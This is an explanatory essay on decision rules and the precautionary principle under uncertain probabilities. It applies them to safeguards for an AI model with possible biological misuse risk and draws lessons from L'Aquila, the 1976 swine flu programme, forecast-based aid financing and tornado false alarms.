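One rule is to prefer an option only if it does better at every probability in the range. The filter does better than doing nothing throughout the range, so the developer can add it without settling which probability is right. The delay is worse than doing nothing at 0.2% and better at 5%, so this rule doesn't rank them. People then tend to fall back on a default, but they may disagree about what the default is. A developer may think it is release, while a critic may think the model should stay unreleased until someone makes the case for releasing it.

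The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that always gives an answer. For each option, find the probability in the range that makes it look worst, and calculate the expected value there. Then choose the option whose worst expected value is highest:

choose the action a with the largest value of min EU(a at p), for p in the range.

At the highest estimate, 5%, the expected cost is $50 million for doing nothing, $25.5 million for the filter and $20 million for the delay, so under the worst-case rule the developer should delay. At the middle of the range, 2.6%, the developer would choose the filter, which has an expected cost of $13.5 million. The delay beats the filter only if the probability is above 3.9%. The worst-case rule therefore gives the most worried adviser a great deal of power over the decision. If that adviser had said 3% instead of 5%, the developer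 would have used the filter instead of spending $20 million on the delay.

A cruder rule, called maximin, is to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If the attack succeeds despite the filter, the total cost is $1,000.5 million, compared with $1,000 million at worst without the filter. So if the delay were not available, the maximin choice would be to do nothing, because the filter might fail. Most cheap precautions might fail, so maximin is a poor guide to them.

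*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on bad cases. One is ambiguity aversion, a reluctance to rely on unknown probabilities. The other is risk avoidance, which means paying more attention to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. The paper argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle. If testing led everyone to agree that the probability of a bad outcome was 1%, someone who is only averse to ambiguity should relax, but someone who avoids risk may still want extra protection.

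Either reason can also support giving the worst case more weight, but not all of it. In the example, a developer who gave three quarters of the weight to the 5% column and one quarter to the 0.2% column would still narrowly choose the filter.

### What an unvalidated test does to the range

Now suppose the developer runs the unvalidated test from the earlier sections, which may be pure noise. The advisers put the chance that it works at between zero and 50%, so the likelihood ratio of a warning is between 1 and 1.86.

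| | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.2% | 5% |
| After a warning | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| After an all-clear | 0.11% | 5% |

Either result widens the range, which statisticians call dilation. Advisers who think the test is worthless keep their old estimates, while those who trust it raise or lower theirs.

The filter is still worth adding after an all-clear, though barely, because the cost-loss rule justifies adding it at any risk above 0.1%. A developer who follows the worst-case rule will delay the release whatever the test shows, because an all-clear can't lower the highest risk estimate as long as the test might be worthless.

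If validation led every adviser to accept at least a 30% chance that the test works, an all-clear would bring the highest estimate down to 3.5%, and the same developer would switch from the delay to the filter. So a very cautious developer has a lot to gain from showing that its tests have even a modest chance of working.

### The precautionary principle in its own words

The precautionary principle grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under it, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment should not treat a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off "cost-effective measures".

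The European Commission set out its own approach in 2000, in a document that Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) calls "generally quite sensible". The Commission wants officials to begin with a scientific evaluation of the possible harm, and to weigh the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. Measures should be proportionate to the level of protection that officials have chosen, and consistent with those taken in similar cases. They are also provisional, so officials should review them as new data arrive, and can make somebody responsible for producing the missing evidence. An AI developer could follow this approach by adding a filter, setting a date to reconsider it and paying for a laboratory study to inform that decision.

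Other wordings are stricter. A group of environmentalists, scientists and officials who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty* (2002), by the legal scholar Richard Stewart, sorts the wordings into four types and criticises the strong ones. The last column of the table applies each type to an AI model that might help people make biological weapons.

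| Version | General rule | For the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty alone does not rule out regulation | Regulators may require a filter |
| Margin of safety | Keep the activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | Safeguards start some way below the capability threshold |
| Best available technology | Use the best protection available, unless there is no appreciable risk | The developer uses the best filters and monitoring it can get |
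| Prohibitory | Ban the activity, unless its supporters show that there is no appreciable risk | The developer can't release the model until it rules the danger out |

In the first version, uncertainty is no reason to do nothing. The last two make the stronger claim that uncertainty requires action. People often defend the weaker claim and then act as though they had established the stronger one. Under Rio's Principle 15, a developer can't use uncertainty as an excuse for not adding a filter, but still has to show that the filter's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

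Sunstein regards the weak claim as a truism, but a useful one, because people sometimes demand certainty. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem. He suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

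Waiting for strong evidence is a sensible default when controls are expensive, but the filter in the example is worth its cost at a probability as low as 0.1%. A developer who put off every control until the evidence was strong would often reject cheap filters that are clearly worthwhile.

### When the precaution is also a risk

Sunstein mainly criticizes the strong version of the precautionary principle. As he defines it, any possible risk to health, safety or the environment calls for regulation, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He objects that precautions create possible risks too. Releasing a model might help someone start an epidemic, but withholding it might delay a vaccine. If any possible risk is enough to forbid an action, the developer may neither release the model nor withhold it.

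It can be unclear which choice is the precautionary one, as with nuclear power. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* reports that 409 reactors opened in the 32 years before the Chernobyl accident and only 194 in the three decades after it. People opposed nuclear power on precautionary grounds because of accidents and long-lived waste. But it could have replaced fossil fuels, so the OECD asks whether the precautionary choice was to abandon nuclear power or to keep it.

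Sunstein thinks the strong version of the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. For example, they notice losses more than benefits they never receive. An attack that used an AI model would be widely reported, but nobody could name the patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived a year earlier.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong version is mainly about who bears the burden of proof. A firm that wants to introduce a product has to research its risks and make the case that it is safe. This avoids the paralysis because the rule applies to the firm, not to the regulator who holds the product back. The approach works less well for AI models, because nobody knows how to prove that a model lacks a capability. Developers can meet the burden if "safe" means showing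 that reasonable safeguards are in place, but if it means ruling the danger out completely, the burden amounts to a ban on the most capable models.

### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner took a different approach in 2006. He accepted that worst-case reasoning is often foolish and asked when it is reasonable. Drawing on John Rawls, he defended maximin when four conditions hold:

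- The decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, or good reason to discount the ones available.
- The decision-maker cares little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that nobody could accept.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

A good filter against help with dangerous pathogens comes close to meeting these conditions. The probability estimates are poor, a pandemic would be unacceptable, and most users would hardly notice the filter. A long delay fails the second condition, because people care a great deal about the medical research and other benefits they would miss. The conditions therefore favour precautions that require people to give up little. But maximin still treats a filter that might fail as no better than no filter, because the worst case is a pandemic either way. To justify such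 a filter, we need a rule that counts making a disaster less likely as a benefit, such as Gilboa and Schmeidler's.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) questions whether Gardiner found the core of the idea. It argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than his principle does, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong. The OECD cites Nassim Taleb and colleagues, who would reserve the precautionary principle for potential ruin and use ordinary risk management everywhere else. A billion-dollar loss would not ruin a whole society, but the worst imaginable engineered pandemic might.

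### Steel's consistency test

Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, answers Sunstein by looking at the standard of evidence. Any version of the principle has to specify how much evidence of harm calls for a precaution, and Steel requires that the same standard, applied to the precaution itself, not count against it.

The mere possibility of disaster is too low a standard for precautionary action, because it can justify opposite decisions. By that standard, a developer should add a filter to a model because the model might help someone start a pandemic. But the developer should also leave the filter out, because it might block the one researcher who would have stopped a natural pandemic.

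Now suppose the standard requires a credible route to disaster and some experimental evidence for at least one step. The worry about the model can meet it, because novices in the computer study answered biology questions about four times as accurately with AI. The worry about a narrow filter probably can't, unless someone finds that the filter blocks a good deal of vaccine research. A long halt is harder to defend than a filter, because if there is good evidence that a model speeds up vaccine development, the worry about halting it may meet the standard too.

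Steel adds that we should prefer the precaution with the lowest cost among those that pass. Together, these requirements satisfy most of what Sunstein wants, because the developer has to consider the risks of taking a precaution as well as the risks of not taking it. But they still allow the developer to act before the evidence is conclusive.

### Stefánsson's doubts

The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson doubts that the principle can work as a decision rule even after repairs like these. In 2019 he proved that two plausible ways of stating it conflict with conditions that many people consider requirements of rational choice. It is hard to combine a special priority for avoiding catastrophe with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

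If a developer may not accept any increase in the risk of catastrophe, however large the benefit, it can hardly release anything. Suppose instead that it may accept an increase of one in a million when the benefit is large enough. After a thousand such decisions, the total increase is about one in a thousand, which the developer would have refused as a single decision.

Stefánsson doesn't claim that this settles the matter. Defenders can reject one of the conditions or accept that the principle doesn't apply in some situations. Some reply that proofs of this kind assume precise probabilities, but others have proved similar results without that assumption. These results are a good reason to use the principle as a check on excuses for inaction and to compare costs and benefits when choosing the precaution. Stewart takes a similar position, rejecting strong versions of the principle as unsound,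 but he thinks regulators should consider people's aversion to large harms and the value of learning more before a risky activity goes ahead.

### The minimum of evidence

Almost everyone who defends precaution agrees that the danger must be realistic. The philosopher Henry Shue calls this an "anti-paranoia requirement". Defenders of precaution disagree about what else is required.

| View | Minimum evidence for a precaution | Can an unvalidated test supply it? |
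|---|---|---|
| Better across the whole range | Even the lowest credible probability is above the action threshold | No, because those who distrust the test won't raise their estimates |
| Worst-case expected value | At the highest credible probability, the precaution is worth its cost | Yes, if a warning raises that estimate enough |
| Rio's Principle 15 | A threat of serious or irreversible damage, and a cost-effective measure | It can help to show the threat, but not that the measure is cost-effective |
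| Gardiner | A realistic outcome that nobody could accept | It can help to show that the outcome is realistic |
| Steel | Evidence at a standard that doesn't also condemn the precaution | Sometimes, most easily for a narrow filter |
| Prohibitory version | An uncertain potential for substantial harm | Yes, but so can almost anything |

An unvalidated test is most useful for showing that a danger is realistic. Once a model answers practical virology questions better than most virologists, it is hard to dismiss the idea of it helping someone with a virus as science fiction. But showing that the danger is realistic also depends largely on the threat model, since a high score with no credible route to harm would not be enough for Gardiner or Steel.

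As with the cost-loss rule, the cheapest precautions may not need the test at all.

### Should scientists decide how much evidence is enough?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements when they accept a hypothesis. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so the scientist must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We should want far more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

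The same applies to the claim that an AI model is safe to release without safeguards. If a false all-clear could contribute to a pandemic and a false alarm would wrongly block a few questions, evaluators should require much more evidence for the all-clear than for the warning.

Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, and can instead report how probable each one is and leave the decision to the people who have to make it. The same report may inform several decisions, and a probability high enough to justify a filter may be too low to justify a halt. There is also a democratic argument for this division of labour, which is that evaluators have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

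Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 by pointing to choices that scientists make long before they report a result. In research on whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which tumours were malignant. A pathologist who counts the borderline cases as malignant will miss fewer real dangers but raise more false alarms.

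AI evaluators make similar choices when they decide how hard to try to elicit a model's abilities, which volunteers to recruit and what score counts as a warning. When Anthropic required a fivefold improvement in volunteers' plans before treating the additional risk as significant, it was judging how bad an error would be as well as judging the biology.

Jeffrey's advice is still good for the last step. A company should publish the score and its uncertainty, because "passed" or "failed" combines a measurement with a decision about risk. Douglas is right that the earlier choices remain, so the company should publish those too and, where possible, show how different choices would change the result.

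People who advise governments have a similar choice. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) classifies the evidence that commenters send to US regulators. It distinguishes issue advocates, who bring evidence that narrows the options to the policy they prefer, from honest brokers, who bring a wider range of evidence and keep more options open.

Imposing a precaution on other people raises a question of fairness. A company that filters its own product mostly spends its own money, but a government that restricts everyone's research because of claims that haven't been established owes the people it restricts a justification they could reasonably accept. This is a reason to demand better evidence from governments, at least when the potential harm is not disastrous.

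### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

Governments have slower tools than companies for dealing with these questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the best AI systems improve markedly from month to month, while major laws usually take years. Companies also keep much of the relevant information to themselves. Some evidence may never become available, because a realistic study of how AI helps people make weapons could break national security laws or international treaties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also discusses this "evidence dilemma".

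Those who want stronger evidence first have several good arguments. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that there is no past data for calibrating estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence. A number can then give a guess more authority than it deserves. The venture capitalist Martin Casado argues that lawmakers should understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems, before they depart from existing rules. Governor Gavin Newsom also wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024.

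Weak evidence can also produce bad rules, and those that become law may last for years, while a developer can adjust a bad filter in days. Some governments decide which models need extra risk management by how much computing power went into training them. Bengio and colleagues warn that these thresholds may become less effective because developers have since found that they can improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers. They also warn that overly broad restrictions on AI for cyberattacks could slow the spread of defensive tools, since attackers and defenders use many of the same methods.

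In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue against waiting for more evidence. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what they can easily measure, and a long safe record can mislead people about a disaster that has never happened before. The space shuttle *Challenger* had completed nine successful flights before it exploded. Industries have also exploited calls for more evidence, as tobacco companies did when they emphasised scientific uncertainty to delay action against smoking.

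Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on releasing certain models is substantive, while a duty to report incidents is a process rule. They accept that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these help produce the missing evidence.

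They list 15 such measures, including registering advanced models, having outsiders assess the risks and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025, the United States had only one of them fully in place, a government AI institute. Documentation duties matter because lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers that could later come up in court. Without a duty to investigate and report dangers, a company may prefer not to know about them.

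Critics worry that these measures would burden developers and lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that major developers already do much of this work, and that if the reports later persuade lawmakers to go further, evidence will have informed the decision. Their reply is convincing for a short incident report, but less so for an expensive outside assessment of every model. It also doesn't justify a mandatory filter or delay, which limits what a developer can offer and still needs a comparison of costs and benefits.

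In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues argued that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks behind it should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Casper and colleagues found the article's proposed milestones too vague to be useful. They also objected that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to industry. Such ties are a good reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

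Bommasani and a larger group were more specific in 2025. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used uncertainty to prevent action, and argued that policy should help produce evidence faster. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. They also recommended strengthening defences that reduce risk with or without AI. For example, better customer checks by companies that sell biological materials would make attacks harder even for people who don't use AI, so the case for these checks depends much less on the disputed probability that AI helps novices.

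The two groups therefore agree on a good deal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise asks policymakers for more transparency and for reporting systems that generate evidence. The two groups disagree mostly about costly measures such as a mandatory delay, which are worthwhile if the probability is at the high end of the range and wasteful if it is at the low end.

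## What happens when other fields act on weak warnings?

Seismologists, aid agencies and public health officials have all had to act on warnings that were probably false. Some had decided in advance how to respond, while others had to improvise.

### L'Aquila, 2009

In January 2009, small earthquakes became more frequent around L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. A local laboratory technician, Gioacchino Giuliani, began predicting larger ones from measurements of radon gas. At least two of his predictions were false alarms, but the media reported them widely and some people left their towns.

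*Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2013) describes how the authorities responded. Government scientists correctly said that nobody had a validated way to predict earthquakes, that such swarms were common in the area and that a large earthquake remained unlikely. On 31 March, the civil protection department brought its expert commission to L'Aquila. The head of the department had told a local official beforehand, in a wiretapped call, that the purpose was to reassure the public. The experts concluded that small shocks were not a sure sign of a strong one. The department's deputy head, who was not a seismologist, wrongly told reporters that there was "no danger" because the shocks were releasing energy.

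Late on 5 April, a stronger shock hit the city. Vincenzo Vittorini and his wife discussed whether to spend the night outside with their daughter, as people in the region often do after a tremor. He remembered the official assurances and persuaded them to stay in. A few hours later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. His wife and daughter were among the seven who died when it destroyed their building.

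In 2012 a court found six scientists and the deputy head guilty of manslaughter. An appeal court acquitted the scientists two years later and reduced the official's sentence.

Jordan estimates that the swarm had raised the probability of a large earthquake perhaps a hundredfold, yet an alarm would still have been more than 100 times as likely to be false as true. It was therefore right to say that a large earthquake probably wasn't coming. But that didn't settle whether a family should sleep outside, which meant only one uncomfortable night. People in L'Aquila already took this precaution, and some of them gave it up because of the reassurance.

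Giuliani's radon readings were an unvalidated test. After the disaster, the Italian government asked ten scientists from nine countries, the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, to review the methods. Their summary, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2009), explains why nobody could say how good such signals were. Researchers seldom published cases in which an earthquake came without a signal, so the hit rate was unknown. They often hadn't recorded what the signal did when no earthquake followed, so the false alarm rate was unknown too.

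The swarm was better evidence than the radon, because seismologists have long records of how earthquakes cluster. But the authorities focused on rebutting Giuliani, and many people took the rebuttal to mean there was no extra danger. An AI developer could make the same mistake by refuting an exaggerated claim about its model and then treating the model as safe.

### Deciding on the response in advance

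The commission wanted scientists to publish probabilities and officials to decide what to do about them, much as Jeffrey had recommended. It also wanted the public to get forecasts in quiet periods, so that people would be used to them when a crisis came. Officials should choose in advance the probability at which they would take each action, and justify their choice by comparing costs and benefits.

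The low probabilities make these warnings difficult to act on. The commission's full report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), notes that the short-term probability of a large earthquake can vary by orders of magnitude but typically stays below 1% a day. Earlier plans had mostly assumed that scientists would eventually make near-certain predictions. More than a decade after L'Aquila, *Decision support system for community earthquake drills* (Azarbakht and Douglas, 2022) still found no comprehensive framework for making decisions from these forecasts.

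California had used preset earthquake alert levels since the early 1990s. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan and Jones, 2010) describes the four levels for the southern San Andreas fault and what happened at each.

| Level | Chance of a major earthquake within three days | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.1% to 1% | Nothing, although this level occurs in most years |
| C | 1% to 5% | Issued a public statement in 2001, but no formal advisory in 2009 |
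| B | 5% to 25% | Told local governments to respond in 1992, but took no direct action in 2004 |
| A | Over 25% | Not reached by 2010 |

The 2009 alert came two weeks before the L'Aquila earthquake. An expert panel met by telephone within four hours of a magnitude 4.8 shock near the fault. It told the state that the chance of a major earthquake over the next several days might be 1% to 5%, 100 to 500 times the usual level. No major earthquake followed there.

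California's panel gave officials the kind of probability estimate that L'Aquila's residents never received. But the alert levels did not lead to consistent action. The 2009 shock was larger and closer to the fault than the 2001 shock, yet only the 2001 shock led to a formal advisory. Officials had agreed on the alert levels, but not firmly enough on what to do at each one.

### Would evacuating L'Aquila have been worthwhile?

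van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010), in *When are mitigation actions warranted*, combined earthquake probabilities with estimates of the damage and a cost-benefit analysis. They found that evacuation is rarely worth its cost, and recommended concentrating on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil.

A rough calculation, with partly invented figures, shows why. The earthquake killed about 0.4% as many people as lived in L'Aquila, a city of some 70,000. Suppose that the chance of such an earthquake in the coming week had been 1%. Each resident's chance of dying in it would have been

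1% × 0.4% = 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000.

If preventing a death is worth $5 million, evacuating one person for the week is worth up to $200, but lodging and lost work would probably cost more. For people in a building where they were ten times as likely to die, leaving would be worth up to $2,000. The same forecast can therefore justify moving a few hundred people out of the most dangerous buildings but not evacuating the whole city.

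Other precautions are cheap enough for everyone. Douglas and Azarbakht (2020), in *Cost–benefit analyses to assess the potential of Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, calculated that actions costing less than 1% of the loss they prevent can be worthwhile in the more earthquake-prone parts of the Mediterranean region, but seldom are in northern Europe. The paper also gives estimates that the risk analyst Gordon Woo made for northern Italy in June 2012, after destructive earthquakes the month before. Applying the cost-loss rule to these estimates gives thresholds for action.

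| Action | Cost | Loss prevented | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove stocks from a petrochemical plant | €20,000 | €20 million | 0.1% |
| Restock emergency supplies | €1,000 | €500,000 | 0.2% |
| Send more soldiers and firefighters | €5,000 | €1 million | 0.5% |

### Should preparedness follow such small changes?

In their 2014 article *Earthquake preparedness should not fluctuate on a daily or weekly basis*, the Canadian seismologists Kelin Wang and Garry Rogers argued that people can do little of use in a day. Wang (2013) had already complained in *Operational Earthquake Prediction* that attempts at prediction distract from the more important work of strengthening buildings. Strong buildings protect people whether or not anyone predicted the earthquake, which matters because, according to Jordan and Jones, fewer than half of large earthquakes have a smaller one nearby in the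 three days before.

In *Operational earthquake forecasting can enhance earthquake preparedness*, Jordan, Marzocchi and colleagues (2014) replied to critics that short-term forecasts should supplement long-term ones. *Experts defend operational earthquake forecasting, counter critiques* (2014), the Seismological Society of America's summary of their reply, quotes Jordan as saying that people deserve whatever information seismology can give them. He and his co-authors thought critics who feared panic or fatigue underestimated the public. They also suggested that an alert could remind people to make their homes safer for the long term.

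Wang and Rogers make a good case about where most of the money should go. But their argument isn't a reason for a family to stay indoors after a strong tremor, because sleeping outside for a night takes nothing away from the building programme. Their objection is strongest when a temporary measure uses money or attention that a permanent one needs.

Other critics doubted the probabilities themselves. Kossobokov, Peresan and Panza (2015), in *On Operational Earthquake Forecast and Prediction Problems*, examined 1,060 days of California's daily forecasts. Five earthquakes caused strong shaking, all in areas that the forecasts had put at the lowest risk. They shook about 100 map squares, although the forecasts implied about 850. Five earthquakes are too few to condemn the whole approach, but forecasts that overstate the danger this much would make many precautions seem more worthwhile than they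 are.

### Paying for aid before the disaster

Aid agencies usually raise money after a disaster. Forecast-based financing lets them spend some money beforehand, and the Red Cross and other agencies have developed a four-step procedure for doing so.

1. **Forecast.** The agency chooses a forecast, for example of river levels, and checks how well it would have predicted past floods.
2. **Trigger.** The agency decides what forecast probability will make it act.
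3. **Action.** A written plan states what staff will do when the forecast reaches the trigger, and where.
4. **Money.** A fund has already agreed to pay for the plan, so it releases the money without a new appeal.

Each trigger comes with an action and a budget, which California's alert levels lacked. Agencies choose the action to suit the forecast. A seasonal forecast with little skill may justify checking supplies and training volunteers, while agencies hold off on evacuation until they have a more reliable forecast a few days before the flood.

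MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd (2021), in *Playing the long game*, set out the condition for the system to save money. After cancelling the losses from missed floods, which appear on both sides, it is

L × hits > C × (hits + false alarms) + ΔC × false alarms,

where C and L are the cost and the preventable loss from the cost-loss rule, and ΔC is any extra cost of acting when no disaster follows, such as damage to the agency's reputation. Aid workers call this "acting in vain". If ΔC is zero, this is the cost-loss rule again: a disaster must follow more than C/L of the activations.

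Suppose that handing out water purification tablets costs $20,000 and prevents $60,000 of harm if a flood comes. The agency can then afford to act in vain up to two times in three. Now suppose that a flood comes once in five years, that the forecast catches 60% of floods and that half of the activations are in vain. The expected numbers are

hits per year = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12,

activations per year = 0.12 / 0.5 = 0.24.

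The agency should expect to act about once every four years and budget an average of $4,800 a year. Half of that spending goes to false alarms, but the programme still prevents $7,200 of harm. Because the budget covers false alarms, a manager doesn't have to explain each one as a failure.

How long an action lasts also matters. Erin Coughlan de Perez and colleagues accounted for this in 2016 when they designed triggers for the Uganda Red Cross. If a household can keep the tablets for a month, distributing them is still worthwhile when the flood arrives two weeks late, whereas people who were evacuated will have gone home by then.

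Some evidence suggests that early aid helps. In July 2020, after forecasts of severe flooding in Bangladesh, a United Nations emergency fund released about $5 million, and the World Food Programme sent part of it as cash to more than 23,000 households. Ashley Pople and colleagues later found that these households were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood than similar households that had not received the money. Because the forecast flood did happen, the study shows the benefit of acting on a correct warning, but not whether warnings are correct often enough to justify the false alarms.

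MacLeod and colleagues warn that agencies have rarely applied the full method, partly because they lack good estimates of losses and forecast skill. They also simulated a million sequences of events and forecasts for each level of skill. An agency acting on seasonal forecasts could plausibly wait more than a decade before it could be confident of having saved money, and the wait can also be long with the hurricane forecasts.

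### The 1976 swine flu programme

In February 1976, a young soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of influenza. Laboratories found that he and several others had a type of virus that normally infects pigs. Scientists thought it was related to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and few people under 50 had antibodies against it. Blood tests later suggested that more than 200 soldiers had caught it, but nobody found it spreading outside the base.

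David Sencer, the director of the Centers for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating nearly everyone in the United States that autumn. President Gerald Ford announced the $135 million programme on 24 March. The expense seemed small compared with the harm from another pandemic like the one in 1918.

The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg investigated the decision for a later health secretary and published *The Swine Flu Affair* in 1978. They found that the experts had thought a pandemic was possible but had not given the politicians a probability. The uncertainty disappeared as the advice was passed up through the government. In a note, the health secretary at the time told the White House budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans.

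Neustadt and Fineberg also criticised officials for "deciding more than had to be decided". The programme combined two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturers had to start making the vaccine in the spring because growing it in eggs took months, but the decision about whether to give it to people could wait until the autumn. Russell Alexander, a member of the vaccine advisory committee, favoured keeping a stockpile and asked what new evidence would change his colleagues' minds, but the government never specified any.

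Sencer's side had a serious argument for doing both. Influenza can cross a country in weeks, while vaccinating 200 million people takes months and each person needs about two weeks to develop protection. A country that waited for an outbreak might vaccinate too late. The government could have reduced that delay by distributing the vaccine to clinics and agreeing to start vaccinating at the first confirmed spread anywhere in the world. But in an outbreak, separating the decisions this way would still have led to some deaths that earlier vaccination could have prevented.

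By October, the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak. The government began vaccinating anyway, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine. In November and December, doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Researchers later estimated the added risk at roughly one case per 100,000 vaccinated people, or more than 400 cases. Trials with a few thousand volunteers could not have detected such a rare effect. The government stopped the programme on 16 December, and no pandemic followed.

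Making the vaccine could have been the right decision even though no pandemic came, just as calling in the snow crews can be right even if the night turns out mild. Vaccinating people was harder to defend, because months without spread had made a pandemic less likely, and an injection can't be undone. An AI developer can also separate preparation from use, for example by building and testing a filter in response to a weak signal and deciding later whether to switch it on.

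### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

A precaution that takes little effort can be worthwhile despite many false alarms, but only if people keep responding. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, by Roulston and Smith, applies the cost-loss rule to Aesop's fable. If responding takes six villagers an hour each, at $10 an hour, and a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each, the villagers should respond whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Responding could be worthwhile even if as many as nine in ten alarms were false, but the villagers in the story gave up after two or three.

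To model this, Roulston and Smith assume that people are less likely to comply when warnings come at lower probabilities, because more of those warnings turn out to be false. In the simplest version, the share who comply equals the warning threshold. A forecaster who warns at 30% gets 30% compliance. They also assume that the forecast probability is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If protection costs almost nothing, the share of all losses prevented is

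t × (1 − t²),

where t is the warning threshold. The first factor is the share of people who comply, and the second is the share of losses that occur after a warning.

| Warning threshold | Share who comply | Losses that follow a warning | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 99% | 10% |
| 30% | 30% | 91% | 27% |
| 58% | 58% | 67% | 38% |
| 80% | 80% | 36% | 29% |

The best threshold for issuing a warning is 1/√3, or about 58%, although the ordinary rule would set it near zero. Roulston and Smith note that the UK's severe weather service used a 60% threshold for its early warnings, which looks far too high unless people respond badly to false alarms.

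This result depends heavily on the assumptions. When Roulston and Smith made high probabilities rare, as they are for extreme events, raising the threshold so that warnings were less frequent helped much less. For rare events and people who were very intolerant of false alarms, it cut the average cost by less than 5%, because such people respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters can hardly ever give.

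Nobody knows how quickly people lose patience with false warnings. Nautilus' *The Last of the Earthquake Predictors* reports that before the 1975 earthquake in Haicheng, China, some residents ignored a correct warning because several earlier ones had been false. But many others left their homes in freezing weather, and the warning saved thousands of lives.

Tornado warnings provide better evidence. About three quarters of those in the United States are false alarms, about the same share as Finley's. In a 2009 study, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes across the country and found more deaths and injuries in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in an area's false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. In 2015, Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less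 likely to take protective action.

JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues found no such effect in 2019. In four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states, a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people would protect themselves. People who thought more warnings were false were slightly more likely to say they took shelter. As Trainor and colleagues had also found, respondents had little idea how often their local warnings were false, so it isn't clear how false alarms would change their behaviour.

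The study of deaths measures the outcome that matters most, but places with many false alarms may also differ in ways the researchers couldn't fully account for. The surveys rely on what people say they do. Together, the study and the surveys suggest that false alarms can reduce compliance, though probably far less steeply than in Roulston and Smith's simple model.

The effect also depends on who has to comply. If the threshold doesn't change the share of people who comply, the model's best threshold is C/L again. A filter that a developer installs works whether or not users believe the warning behind it, but a precaution that relies on staff investigating every alert, or on a board agreeing to delay another release, is more vulnerable to fatigue.

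### Where the comparison with AI fails

These fields can learn from many recorded events. The US weather service issues thousands of tornado warnings in a few years and can count how many were false. Aid agencies can run a flood forecast on past decades and see when it would have triggered. Nobody can do either for AI catastrophes, since none has happened.

Seismologists can also use records of small earthquakes to estimate how often large ones occur. According to the 2011 commission report, an active fault system produces about 10,000 magnitude 2 earthquakes for every magnitude 6 earthquake. Such estimates are possible because the relationship holds over a wide range of sizes. Researchers can count minor misuses of AI, but they have no comparable law for estimating the frequency of catastrophes from that count, and they don't know whether the two have the same causes.

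Weather forecasters use equations for air and water as well as past records. Those equations still apply in a storm larger than any on record, which gives some reason to trust the forecast. No tested theory connects an AI model's score on a virology test to the number of people who will attempt an attack, or to their chance of success.

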